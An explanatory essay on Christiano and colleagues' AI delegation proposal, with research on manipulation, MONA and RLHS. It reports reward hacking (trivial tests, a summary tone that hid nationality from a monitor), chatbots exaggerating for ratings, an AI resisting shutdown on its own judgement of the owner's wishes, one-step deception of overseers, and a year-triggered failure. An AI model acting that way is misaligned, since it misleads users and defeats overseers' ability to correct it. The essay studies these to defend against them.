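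In the online discussion of the 2021 report, a reader pointed out that a chain of delegates could lead into a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can predict likely futures well enough to gain power and still be unable to predict people in strange ones. Christiano replied that he wants delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, ideally so closely that none of them could tell the difference. This restriction makes the AI's task easier but excludes some of the most thoughtful people Nora might have chosen.

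Regret is harder to handle. A delegate may discover that her situation is bad because of something the AI did earlier. Perhaps it has no way to get her food that night, and she wishes it had acted differently last month. The AI should use her complaint to choose a better action today. Christiano imagines the AI "backing up" when it predicts that it can't get people what they want in one future, and looking for an earlier action that leads to a future where it can.

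But a delegate who understands this has a reason to stay silent. If she admits that the AI made a mistake ten years ago, the AI will choose a different action, and the world she lives in will never come about. She might say she is satisfied instead. Christiano grants that it isn't clear how to deal with this. He thinks the problem is even worse for many other proposals for defining what an AI should value, which avoid it only by being vague about what "values" means.

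### The version of 2012

The procedure is a form of indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's name for a family of approaches to giving an AI its goals. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, these approaches specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition is another such approach.

Christiano had already tried to state such a goal exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He thought the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

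In this definition, H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, and T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The person described by H works with T for as long as he likes and then produces a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible. Before settling on a number, the imagined person could use T to create pleasant surroundings, simulate a community of colleagues, and simulate the AI to see how well it was behaving.

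The AI would only have to reason about what this computation would produce, and nobody would ever run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly.

A central dispute in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, was whether an AI could reason about U. Christiano argued that people can see that U would be low if the AI tortured anyone, so an AI as smart as people could see it too. One commenter replied with a variation in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code from which nobody can recover the scan in practice. The commenter argued that people who know where the hash came from would still expect the person to condemn torture, but an AI couldn't work that out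 from the definition alone. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The commenter doubted that it would know what to ask.

The imagined person might also change in unwelcome ways. He would soon realise that he was hypothetical, and Christiano admitted that this would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter worried that the simulated people might be selfish and have the AI serve them instead of living people.

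*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the designers would make moral choices while believing they were making technical ones. For instance, they might leave hunger out of H because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others.

Christiano gives three reasons for preferring the 2021 version. His main worry about the old one was that an AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the definition relied on imaginary people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions. The new version needs only fairly easy predictions about people living in the real world with an AI protecting them. Finally, it uses the kind of answers that a realistic elicitation method could provide, whereas the old one depended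 on mathematical facts far too complex for anyone to derive.

But the new version is less precise. The 2012 goal is a single well-defined number, whereas nobody has specified how to combine the delegates' scores or what the AI should do with their regrets.

### Judging one day at a time

The second premise is that people can judge their own safety in familiar terms. This premise looks stronger when each person has to judge their safety over only one day, because words like "human" rarely become unclear in that time.

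When Nora judges a day, she has to consider more than meals and sleep. If she considered only comfort, she might choose the version of herself who spent tomorrow in bed, and a long series of such choices would produce a comfortable person with nothing useful to say about the mats. This is presumably why Christiano and colleagues want her to choose the person whose decisions she most trusts. But "Would tomorrow's Nora decide well?" is a less straightforward question than "Did she eat?" Nora can learn from narrow answers what tomorrow's Nora did, whom she met and how long she slept, and she has to judge from these facts whether to trust that version's decisions.

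She may judge wrongly. Somebody could also have influenced tomorrow's Nora in a way that neither of them can notice and that the facts about her day wouldn't reveal.

### Errors that accumulate

The third premise is that people given time become wiser, and a long chain of delegates gives them many chances to go wrong instead. Suppose each daily choice has a probability e of an error that sends the chain in a bad direction. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability of no error in n steps is

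(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Chance of an error each day | No error after 10 years (3,650 steps) | No error after 100 years (36,500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | Practically zero |

Even a very careful person would therefore probably make at least one serious error within a century.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of reaching good conclusions has always depended on a "bucket brigade", in which each day's self passes the work to the next. They can still change as slowly and carefully as before when an AI acts on their wishes.

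Ordinary life also suggests why the table is too pessimistic. People often notice their mistakes. Suppose that whenever Nora is off course, she has a 1% chance each day of finding out and recovering, so an error lasts about 100 days on average. In the long run, her chance of being on course on any given day is

c / (e + c),

where c is the daily chance of recovery. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about 99%. These figures stay the same however long the chain gets, while the chance of a perfect record keeps falling.

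However, some errors destroy the ability to recover. Nora might join a group that teaches its members to treat every doubt as a sickness. If she makes an error once in 1,000 days and one error in ten is irreversible, she has a 31% chance of making an irreversible error within ten years and a 97% chance within a century. Correction can make the chain reliable only if irreversible errors are far rarer than ordinary ones, or if other people can correct Nora's errors when she no longer can.

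Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary life is that people don't ordinarily search through millions of possible tomorrows and choose the most appealing one. If Nora's judgement has a blind spot, such a search is more likely than an ordinary day to lead to a person who appeals to her because of it. Christiano and colleagues mention this kind of adverse selection in a footnote and suggest that delegating to a range of people may be better than delegating to one favourite.

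The AI may make errors too, and people may be unable to measure how often. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on catastrophic failures that are too rare to show up in random samples of an AI's behaviour but can become much more likely when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A low error rate in the first few years of delegation would not rule out such a failure.

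### Whether the last delegate will know

The fourth premise, that wiser people can answer the hard questions, may be false. Ines might learn everything about the pulses in thirty years of study and still be unsure how to weigh a mat against homes for 2,500 people. Christiano and colleagues reply that future people can build every kind of tool, including any AI that people might otherwise have built today, and can grow and change over many generations, so if they can't solve the problem, there isn't really any hope of a solution.

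This is a good reason to prefer later people to present ones, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. Some accounts of idealised judgement also imply that there may be no answer until people choose one. In that case Ines can still choose, and her choice would at least be better informed than Nora's.

A moral realist might think that an advanced AI could find the right answer much sooner. The procedure allows for this, because any delegate may hand the question to an AI. The delegate would then need grounds for trusting the AI's moral judgement, which is the same difficulty that led people to delegate.

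Christiano and colleagues think an AI today needs to understand only that future people will be unhappy if they have lost their power to decide. They don't expect it to predict distant people's opinions in any detail, so it wouldn't need to know exactly what Ines will think in thirty years.

In Nora's case, the AI may have no idea whether Ines will conclude that the mats matter. If p is the probability that she will, the scores she gave in the two versions of the story produce these averages:

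- warming at once: 9 × (1 − p)
- waiting: 8 × (1 − p) + 9 × p, which equals 8 + p

Waiting is better if p is above 10%. The AI can reach this conclusion without understanding the mats, because waiting is only a small loss to Ines if they don't matter and saves something irreplaceable if they do.

The result in this example depends mostly on the option to wait. If a delay of thirty years meant that ten million people never got homes, waiting might score only 2 when the mats don't matter. With the other scores unchanged, waiting would be better only if p were above 7/16, or about 44%. The AI would then need a much better idea of what Ines would conclude, so it would again have to predict answers to a broad question.

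The AI must predict the whole chain of delegates as well as its last member. Christiano and colleagues hope this is feasible because a power-seeking AI faces a similar task: it has to gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for still later copies. An AI that works for people only needs to understand two more things, what they mean by "safe" and how they want to change. If this extra work is small, an AI as smart as its rivals should manage it.

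### Gaining influence and holding it in trust

The first premise contains the assumption that an AI can gather influence in a competitive world and hold it for people who haven't yet decided what they want. Christiano examined this assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy. Christiano assumes that people can do something similar with an unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals they don't share. An AI working for people could turn any plan the unaligned AI has for shaping the distant future into a plan for gaining flexible influence, such as money or computing power that can serve many different goals later. If people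 and their AIs began with 90% of the world's resources, they could then expect to keep roughly 90% of the influence over its future.

In a long debate with Christiano, Wei Dai pointed out that an unaligned AI pursues a particular goal, not influence in general. An AI without a long-term goal of its own can't literally copy the procedure that produced the unaligned AI's plan. For instance, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may do best by turning every mine and power station into equipment for making paperclips, which would be useless to people who later decide they want hospitals. Christiano answered that the assumption is about exactly this. It holds if good plans for a specific goal also translate into good plans for flexible influence, and he was interested in the ways it could fail.

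One way an unaligned AI could gain influence is that people also care about the present. Suppose people control 90% of resources and spend half of that on living well now, while the AI invests all of its 10%. People then have 45% invested against the AI's 10%, so the AI's share of the long-term future rises from 10% to 18%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, particularly if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term.

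Dai also thought that an AI that obeys people will lose ground to one that pursues its goals without interference, because people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't. Christiano said that he imagined the AI acting on a wish such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than on an order to start a car company because its owner had heard that they were profitable. The AI could then choose a better business.

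This reply makes the AI more competitive, but gives it more discretion in interpreting what its owner wants. Dai asked what would happen if the owner tried to switch it off and it believed that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Christiano thought that people want to be able to correct their AI, among other things, and that a well-calibrated AI that resisted correction should be right on average. Such an AI could still be wrong in a particular owner's case. His answer also relies on the AI's judgement of what the owner would want after reflection, which is a broad question. She could partly avoid these problems by including a narrow question in her daily judgement, such as whether the AI stopped when she told it to.

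Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and an AI can't preserve people's influence for them once they have given it away.

In the 2021 report the assumption also covers people's safety. Christiano and colleagues suppose that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy while an AI pursues complex plans on their behalf, and that people accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for instructions and provide the basics by present moral standards. Both are easier to believe in a peaceful world. An unaligned rival doesn't have to supply anyone with food and air, and it could threaten people to make their AIs give way. The assumption would then fail even if the two sides were equally good at making money.

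### Using elicited facts to improve feedback

The Alignment Research Center has also described a simpler use for elicitation, in which developers would train an AI to propose actions that people like. This is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The two methods would be the same if people had all of the model's knowledge. When people lack some of it, elicitation would give them the important facts before they rate an action.

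Nora would then make the decision herself. After learning from the reporter that nobody could restore the mats, she might reject the plan. This method avoids predicted chains of delegates and most questions about imaginary worlds. But Nora judges with the concepts she has today, so the method is much better at stopping plans with plainly bad results than at choosing between two plans that both look acceptable.

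If people keep rating the AI's proposals every day, they become the delegates themselves, and nobody has to predict their opinions. Christiano has said that asking people only about their own future would be ideal. This approach fails if the AI does irreversible damage before they can recognise it. For example, an AI might fail to gather any resources for twenty years, and its owners might notice only when they first asked it for something expensive. Predicted delegates are meant to reveal such a failure at the beginning.

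One participant in the same discussion worried about satisfying wishes that people would disown if they could examine their own minds as closely as a model's. Some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead, and better information about a plan would help them do it. This method therefore depends more on present people's values than the delegation procedure does.

The Center's later work treats the choice of what to reward as a separate problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists "something to align to" as one ingredient of the Center's plan. This is a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores a model's outputs or perhaps states of the world. The number U from 2012 would have the right form, but the delegation procedure would first need exact rules for combining scores and handling regret.

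The list also includes a tool, which ARC marks as optional, for determining whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, applies the idea to camera tampering in the vault. Such a tool could support the claim that people who look safe are safe, but it wouldn't help Nora choose between two versions of herself who are both perfectly safe.

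### Which decisions can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes up the same idea on a larger scale. It argues that people should prepare for many challenges besides alignment in a period when AI might speed up progress dramatically. It considers the objection that they should leave the other challenges until they have an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that shares their aims. According to this objection, such an AI could solve those problems better than people can. Developing a drug by hand, for example, would make a difference only until AI could discover drugs, and the early work would hardly matter after that.

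The objection is convincing for a drug, because a better researcher can still work on the disease next year, although patients suffer in the meantime. It is much weaker for a decision that prevents people from choosing later, such as warming the ocean before the superintelligence arrives. Even a theory that nobody needs until later can be worth some early work if the AI's design depends on it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers this possibility for the theory of rational choice, but he isn't convinced that people have to work out that subject themselves rather than delegate it to an AI.

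*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also observes that success at one challenge should help with others. If people use AI early on to improve how society reasons, decision-makers are less likely to mishandle later problems through ignorance or manipulation. This gives some support to the third premise, but people have to work to make it true, since they may not become wiser with time alone.

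*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is morally good for the universe. It also lists the questions of how to reach a state without a significant yearly risk of human extinction, and how to avoid authoritarianism or lock-in, where some arrangement becomes permanent. Christiano and colleagues' approach needs the same conditions, because people can't become wiser if they die out, and their wisdom has no effect if a permanent regime ignores it.

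The agenda also warns against racing to build ever more capable AI. Some safety problems might take years or decades to solve, and people need to move slowly even to notice them. But countries and companies that expect to lose a race may not agree to wait, and if only some of them join a reflection, the others remain free to settle the moon.

People also can't postpone the decision about how long to wait. If Nora's settlement bans warming the ocean for thirty years, ten million people will spend those years without the homes it promised them. Someone has to decide now whether thirty years is too long, using present ideas of what the homes are worth and a guess at how much Ines will learn.

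## Manipulation that narrow questions do not reveal

Waiting thirty years for Ines's verdict on the mats helps only if the verdict is still her own. Somebody who wants to warm the ocean could spend those years influencing what she reads and whom she meets, until she sincerely concludes that the mats don't matter. Christiano and colleagues call this subtle manipulation, which changes what people conclude without their being able to notice anything wrong. Narrow questions don't reveal it, so their plan to leave hard evaluations to future people needs some other defence.

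### Why the reporter gives no warning

Nora can learn from a narrow reporter that tomorrow's version of her has eaten, slept and not been shot. She may not be able to learn from it that a charming stranger at lunch moved that version towards an opinion she would reject today. If he lied, she can ask about the lie, but a skilled manipulator may not need to lie. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that slowly changes a person's values with hardly any effects she could observe in the short term.

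The reporter misses such manipulation because the test for narrow elicitation lets it treat as chance any cause that people can't model. Nobody can explain in detail why one remark stays in a person's mind and another doesn't. If Nora asks why her future self became fond of an idea, the reporter may answer "partly chance", even if somebody chose every word she heard for its effect on her.

She could ask instead whether anything she wouldn't approve of has influenced her decision. But that is a broad question, because the answer depends on what she would think of influences she doesn't understand. Christiano and colleagues expect that the methods they explored couldn't answer it, and they don't ask the AI about manipulation. They rely instead on manipulation being rare by default, because an influence that turns someone towards one particular strange conclusion seldom arises unless somebody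 carefully selects it.

### A thousand advertisements

In one example, a brilliant marketer wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. An observer who followed her thinking through those years would see nothing wrong with it. If an AI asked her how things turned out, she would say she was delighted, so an AI that aims for her approval has a reason to help the marketer.

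Before she saw the advertisement, though, she could have seen many others. She doesn't know how advertisements affect her values, so she has no strong preference about which one she sees. Suppose there are 1,000 that look equally good to her beforehand. For each, the AI predicts what she would later think of a plan to fill the world with paperclips. One version of her approves, which counts as +1, and 999 versions are opposed, which counts as −1 each. The average verdict is

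(1 × 1 + 999 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.998,

and the AI rejects the plan. Nobody had to explain how the advertisement works or even discover that it was manipulative. It was enough that she would almost never have reached this verdict from other starting points that looked just as good.

The average needs a limit on how strongly anyone can vote. If the one convert could vote +10,000, the average would be about +9, and the plan would pass.

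A rare verdict can also be right. Suppose one of a thousand novels in the settlement's library would make Nora understand, for good reasons, that the mats matter, but she can't tell beforehand which one. The average for protecting the mats is again −0.998, so the procedure discards a real insight just as it discarded the paperclip verdict. This happens only when the alternatives look equally good in advance. If Nora prefers the version of herself who spent ten years studying the mats, the AI doesn't average that version with others who did something else, so what she learned through deliberate study still counts.

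The AI must also consider advertisements that the marketer could have shown but didn't. Christiano and colleagues already doubted whether people can expect answers about actions that the AI itself rejects, and here it has to reason about someone else's options. An AI that never suspects a marketer can't protect people from him. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case is an AI that knows somebody is trying to influence people but can't list the particular actions he considered. They hope that the general reasoning the AI uses to predict the marketer's success also lets it predict what people would have concluded without him. They consider this plausible but far from certain.

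### When most conditions are bad for people

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own rule. Suppose people can think clearly only in a certain kind of air. In slightly different air they feel fine at first and then very slowly go mad, so slowly that an outside observer can't tell that anything has gone wrong. The AI considers 1,000 atmospheres for Nora's settlement, all of which look equally good to her. In three of them she stays sane and opposes the paperclip plan. In the other 997 she goes mad in a way that makes her approve of it. The average verdict is now

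(997 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) / 1,000 = +0.994,

so the rule that blocked the marketer sides with the insane. It can't distinguish a rare condition that people need for sound reasoning from a rare condition that an attacker picked.

The sane versions would have little influence even if madness made the others vote at random. Their three votes would move the expected average to −0.003, while chance would typically move the result by about 0.03 in either direction.

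The proposed repair still averages the verdicts from the possible situations, unless there is an argument that one situation most resembles the conditions to which people are adapted. In that case, the AI should give more weight to the verdict reached in that situation. The AI can do this without knowing why strange air drives people mad, as long as it notices which air people have always breathed. Christiano and colleagues reject the simpler rule of favouring whatever would happen by default, because an attacker may already have arranged for his advertisement to come on next.

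To reverse the result in the example, the AI would have to give each of the three familiar atmospheres more than 332 times the weight of an unfamiliar one. Weights that large do harm if misplaced. A weight above 999 on the marketer's advertisement would make it outweigh all the others combined, so he would have a strong reason to make it look as traditional as possible.

The repair also biases the AI against anything new. People lived without writing for most of their history, but few would say that literacy has damaged their judgement. An AI that strongly favours old conditions might keep people from new kinds of schooling, or from medicines that help them think, even when these would make them wiser. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an uncertain AI could isolate people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. Isolation has obvious drawbacks for the people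 who live in it, and an agreement fails if one party gains by breaking it.

They regard this as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem, and they expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first because there is no intelligent opponent. That is reasonable for air, but less reassuring when an attacker is also involved in the new condition, as when a company sells a device that changes how people concentrate. If most versions of Nora who use the device reach one verdict and a few who don't reach another, the average favours the users and the presumption favours the others, so the AI has to know which kind of case it faces.

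### Judging before and judging after

A foresight evaluation judges an action by its predicted results before anyone takes it. A hindsight evaluation uses the judgments of people who have lived through the results. The paperclip advertisement fails a foresight evaluation because a woman who sees a prediction of herself obsessed with paperclips will object. She gives it the highest rating in a hindsight evaluation, after the advertisement has made her obsessed.

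In the 2021 report's training procedure, the predictor learns in hindsight, by comparing its forecasts with what happened. People then choose between actions in foresight, by looking at the forecasts. An online post about the report argues that choosing in foresight protects people from subtle manipulation. If they waited and rated the results afterwards, even a perfect narrow reporter wouldn't protect them, because the highest ratings would come from futures in which something had changed the raters.

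The post also describes how a procedure that seems to use foresight can end up relying on hindsight. A society devoted to paperclips is clearly bad, but a real future might have technologies, ideologies and social norms that nobody today can assess. Its people might be happy because things went well or because somebody manipulated them. An evaluator who can't tell which will be tempted to rank futures by how happy their inhabitants seem, and the manipulated ones will then rank as high as any. Christiano agrees that realistic futures are far too complicated for people in 2022 to judge. He and his colleagues call the bad ones "flourishing-prime" because they are hard to distinguish from flourishing.

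An evaluation made in advance can also depend on hindsight if the evidence contains future people's judgments. Suppose the predictor forecasts reports that future people write about their world, instead of camera footage. In the extreme case, it forecasts a single sentence, "We are doing very well." An evaluator who reads this today can only repeat the future writer's verdict. The same is true if she sees predicted footage of someone writing the report.

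### People in one future judging another

A decoupled evaluation asks people in one possible future to judge a different one. The delegates in the 2021 report do this by comparing predicted worlds instead of rating the world they live in. Christiano and colleagues want this separation because it may be much easier for an AI to make people content than to earn money for them in a competitive economy.

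Suppose Nora's AI can spend ten years either flattering her or gathering resources for her. The Nora who results from each choice would score the two futures out of 10 as follows.

| Who judges | The future with flattery | The future with resources |
|---|---|---|
| Nora after ten years of flattery | 10 | 2 |
| Nora after ten years of gathering resources | 1 | 7 |

If each Nora scores her own future, the flattery future wins by 10 to 7, but if each scores the other's, the resources future wins by 2 to 1. In the second case, more flattery can't raise the flattery future's score, because the flattered Nora no longer judges it. It could still make her more hostile to the resources future and lower the score she gives it. If she gave it 0, the flattery future would win by 1 to 0. Adding judges from many other futures would dilute her vote, much as 999 other viewers outvote the one who saw the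 paperclip advertisement.

Decoupling protects people's judgement, and narrow elicitation protects the evidence they base it on. Christiano mostly accepts this division, which requires evidence so basic that nobody could corrupt it without leaving obvious traces. He counts people living normally, eating normal food and breathing normal air as evidence of this kind.

Judges from another future may understand little about the future they are judging, and their preferences may differ from those of everyone in it. Christiano answers that later people will at least be better informed, and will hopefully have learned everything an AI knew in 2022. This makes them better judges than people today, but an attacker will also have had more years to influence them.

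### Rewarding steps that look promising

Experiments with language models have tested both foresight and hindsight as training signals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on foresight. The title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later, so a system can learn to do something now that will make a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA rewards each action only with

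r(immediate) + r(approval).

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count. A system can still learn long plans this way, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which scored well if it passed those tests. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Such programs scored well in training but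 did badly on independent tests. Both models received the same feedback at each step, but the one trained with MONA had lower training scores and wrote better programs.

The second experiment is closer to subtle manipulation. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

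0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4, even though a monitor read every summary and found almost no trace of nationality. This model had learned to describe English applicants more gloomily than Welsh applicants with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell steeply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality hardly affected its score.

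In a variation on this task, the approval for each summary depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The tone of the summaries began to signal nationality again, although training still ignored all later rewards. This is a small example of hindsight creep, because the approval now came from an outcome that the summary could influence. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly expect a high reward and raise the price, and the overseer would then approve of the trick without learning about it.

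MONA does not prevent a system from deceiving the overseer within a single step. A system trained this way still gains from ten seconds of talk that convince the overseer its next step is wise, even though it gains nothing from an advertisement that wins approval in five years. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, which may require very small steps for a very capable system.

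The method also loses good plans that nobody understands beforehand. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that this loss was too great to justify using the method on the systems of the time, and presented MONA as preparation for much stronger ones.

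### Rewarding results that people have seen

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) recommends something close to the opposite. It studies chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who rates such a chatbot right after the conversation is rating how well she expects her purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by exaggerating. The paper proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the customer buys and what she then discovers about it before the chatbot is rated. The chatbot's claims can affect what she buys but not whether the product has the features she needs, so false claims no longer raise the rating.

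Liang and colleagues trained one version of a Llama 3 chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings after simulated outcomes. A larger language model played the customers in both cases. They recruited 200 people online, who shopped in ten scenarios with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and learned after buying whether the product met it. The researchers scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

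| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, even though the first chatbot left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The study is good evidence that judging a system before seeing the results can fail badly when the judge depends on that system for her facts.

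However, the shoppers' requirements were fixed, so the chatbot could not change what they wanted. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, complex processes with many stages.

### Why the two remedies conflict

In the shop, the judge lacks a fact, and judging in hindsight solves this because the outcome supplies it. Learning that a television isn't 8K doesn't change anyone's idea of a good television. In the programming task, the system influences the evaluation itself, so a good outcome is no longer evidence of good work, and judging in hindsight rewards the system for that influence.

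Farquhar and colleagues describe the shopping study as using hindsight feedback against a one-step trick, telling a customer what she wants to hear. They worry that such feedback can reward tricks that take several steps. They would keep foresight feedback and deal with one-step deception through scalable oversight, methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone.

Narrow elicitation would provide this kind of help. "Does this television have 8K resolution?" is a narrow question, so a shopper with an honest reporter could rate the chatbot accurately before buying anything. She wouldn't need hindsight to identify the mistakes in this study. This favours Farquhar and colleagues' approach if such a reporter exists. Otherwise, Liang and colleagues' remedy is better for a shop.

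But some knowledge comes only from living with a result, such as whether a person enjoys a new way of life. This knowledge matters more over thirty years than for a single purchase, but the result also has more time to change the person judging it. If the marketer succeeded, a faithful simulation would end with the woman content and recommending paperclips.

### How hard foresight has to be

If safety depends on foresight, people must be able to judge futures before they arrive. The online post concludes that they will need much better ways to do so, perhaps with AI assistance such as debate, because evaluators who understand nothing about a future can only defer to the people living in it.

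Christiano replied that this was probably their biggest disagreement. He doesn't expect the necessary judgements to be very hard, because each delegate has to look only a short way ahead. He would leave it to someone in 2029 to judge whether people in 2030 were doing well, rather than try to judge that in 2022, and he would rely on someone in 2028 to establish that 2029 was going well. People's reasoning then doesn't have to improve as fast as AI does, because their own AI protects them while they take their time.

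Christiano has in mind something like a whitelist of the influences people want, so they also wouldn't have to examine each influence for signs of manipulation. Nora might list her friends, her teachers and the settlement's library. She wouldn't have to work out what was wrong with the paperclip advertisement, because it wouldn't be on her list.

Christiano concedes a difficulty that Wei Dai often raises. People value the social processes through which their views develop, but they also use those processes to compete for influence over each other, and AI advisers could help them do it. Nora may want to hear what her friends think, and they may repeat an argument that somebody's AI designed. Christiano calls the process "definitely a bit scary" and isn't very confident that people would manage it well even if alignment were not a worry. He again defends it by comparing it with ordinary life.

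### How strongly AI can move opinions

That comparison is less reassuring if future influences are much stronger than today's. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong some influences already are, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

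The AI systems shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. This was even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had been paid to research them for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

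The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

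A narrow reporter could help with the falsehoods, since "Is this figure correct?" is a narrow question. It would help less with true statements, which were about as persuasive. If someone hears 37 true claims supporting the same side and asks about each one, the reporter will confirm them all. She can also ask whether her partner left out anything important, but what counts as important is partly a matter of judgement.

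Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned similar people to different conversations and compared them, so they could measure the influence even though people couldn't detect it. The average over a thousand advertisements works on the same principle. Nora can't run the experiment on herself, so her AI would have to predict what the other versions of her would have concluded.

The effects faded considerably. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

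This makes it seem far-fetched that present systems could create a ten-second advertisement that takes over someone's life five years later. But these systems were following a general instruction to persuade by giving information, and nobody had selected their messages for their effects on a particular person years later. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. Nora might well put an AI adviser on her whitelist, and she would talk to it every day, long before the effect of the previous conversation had faded.
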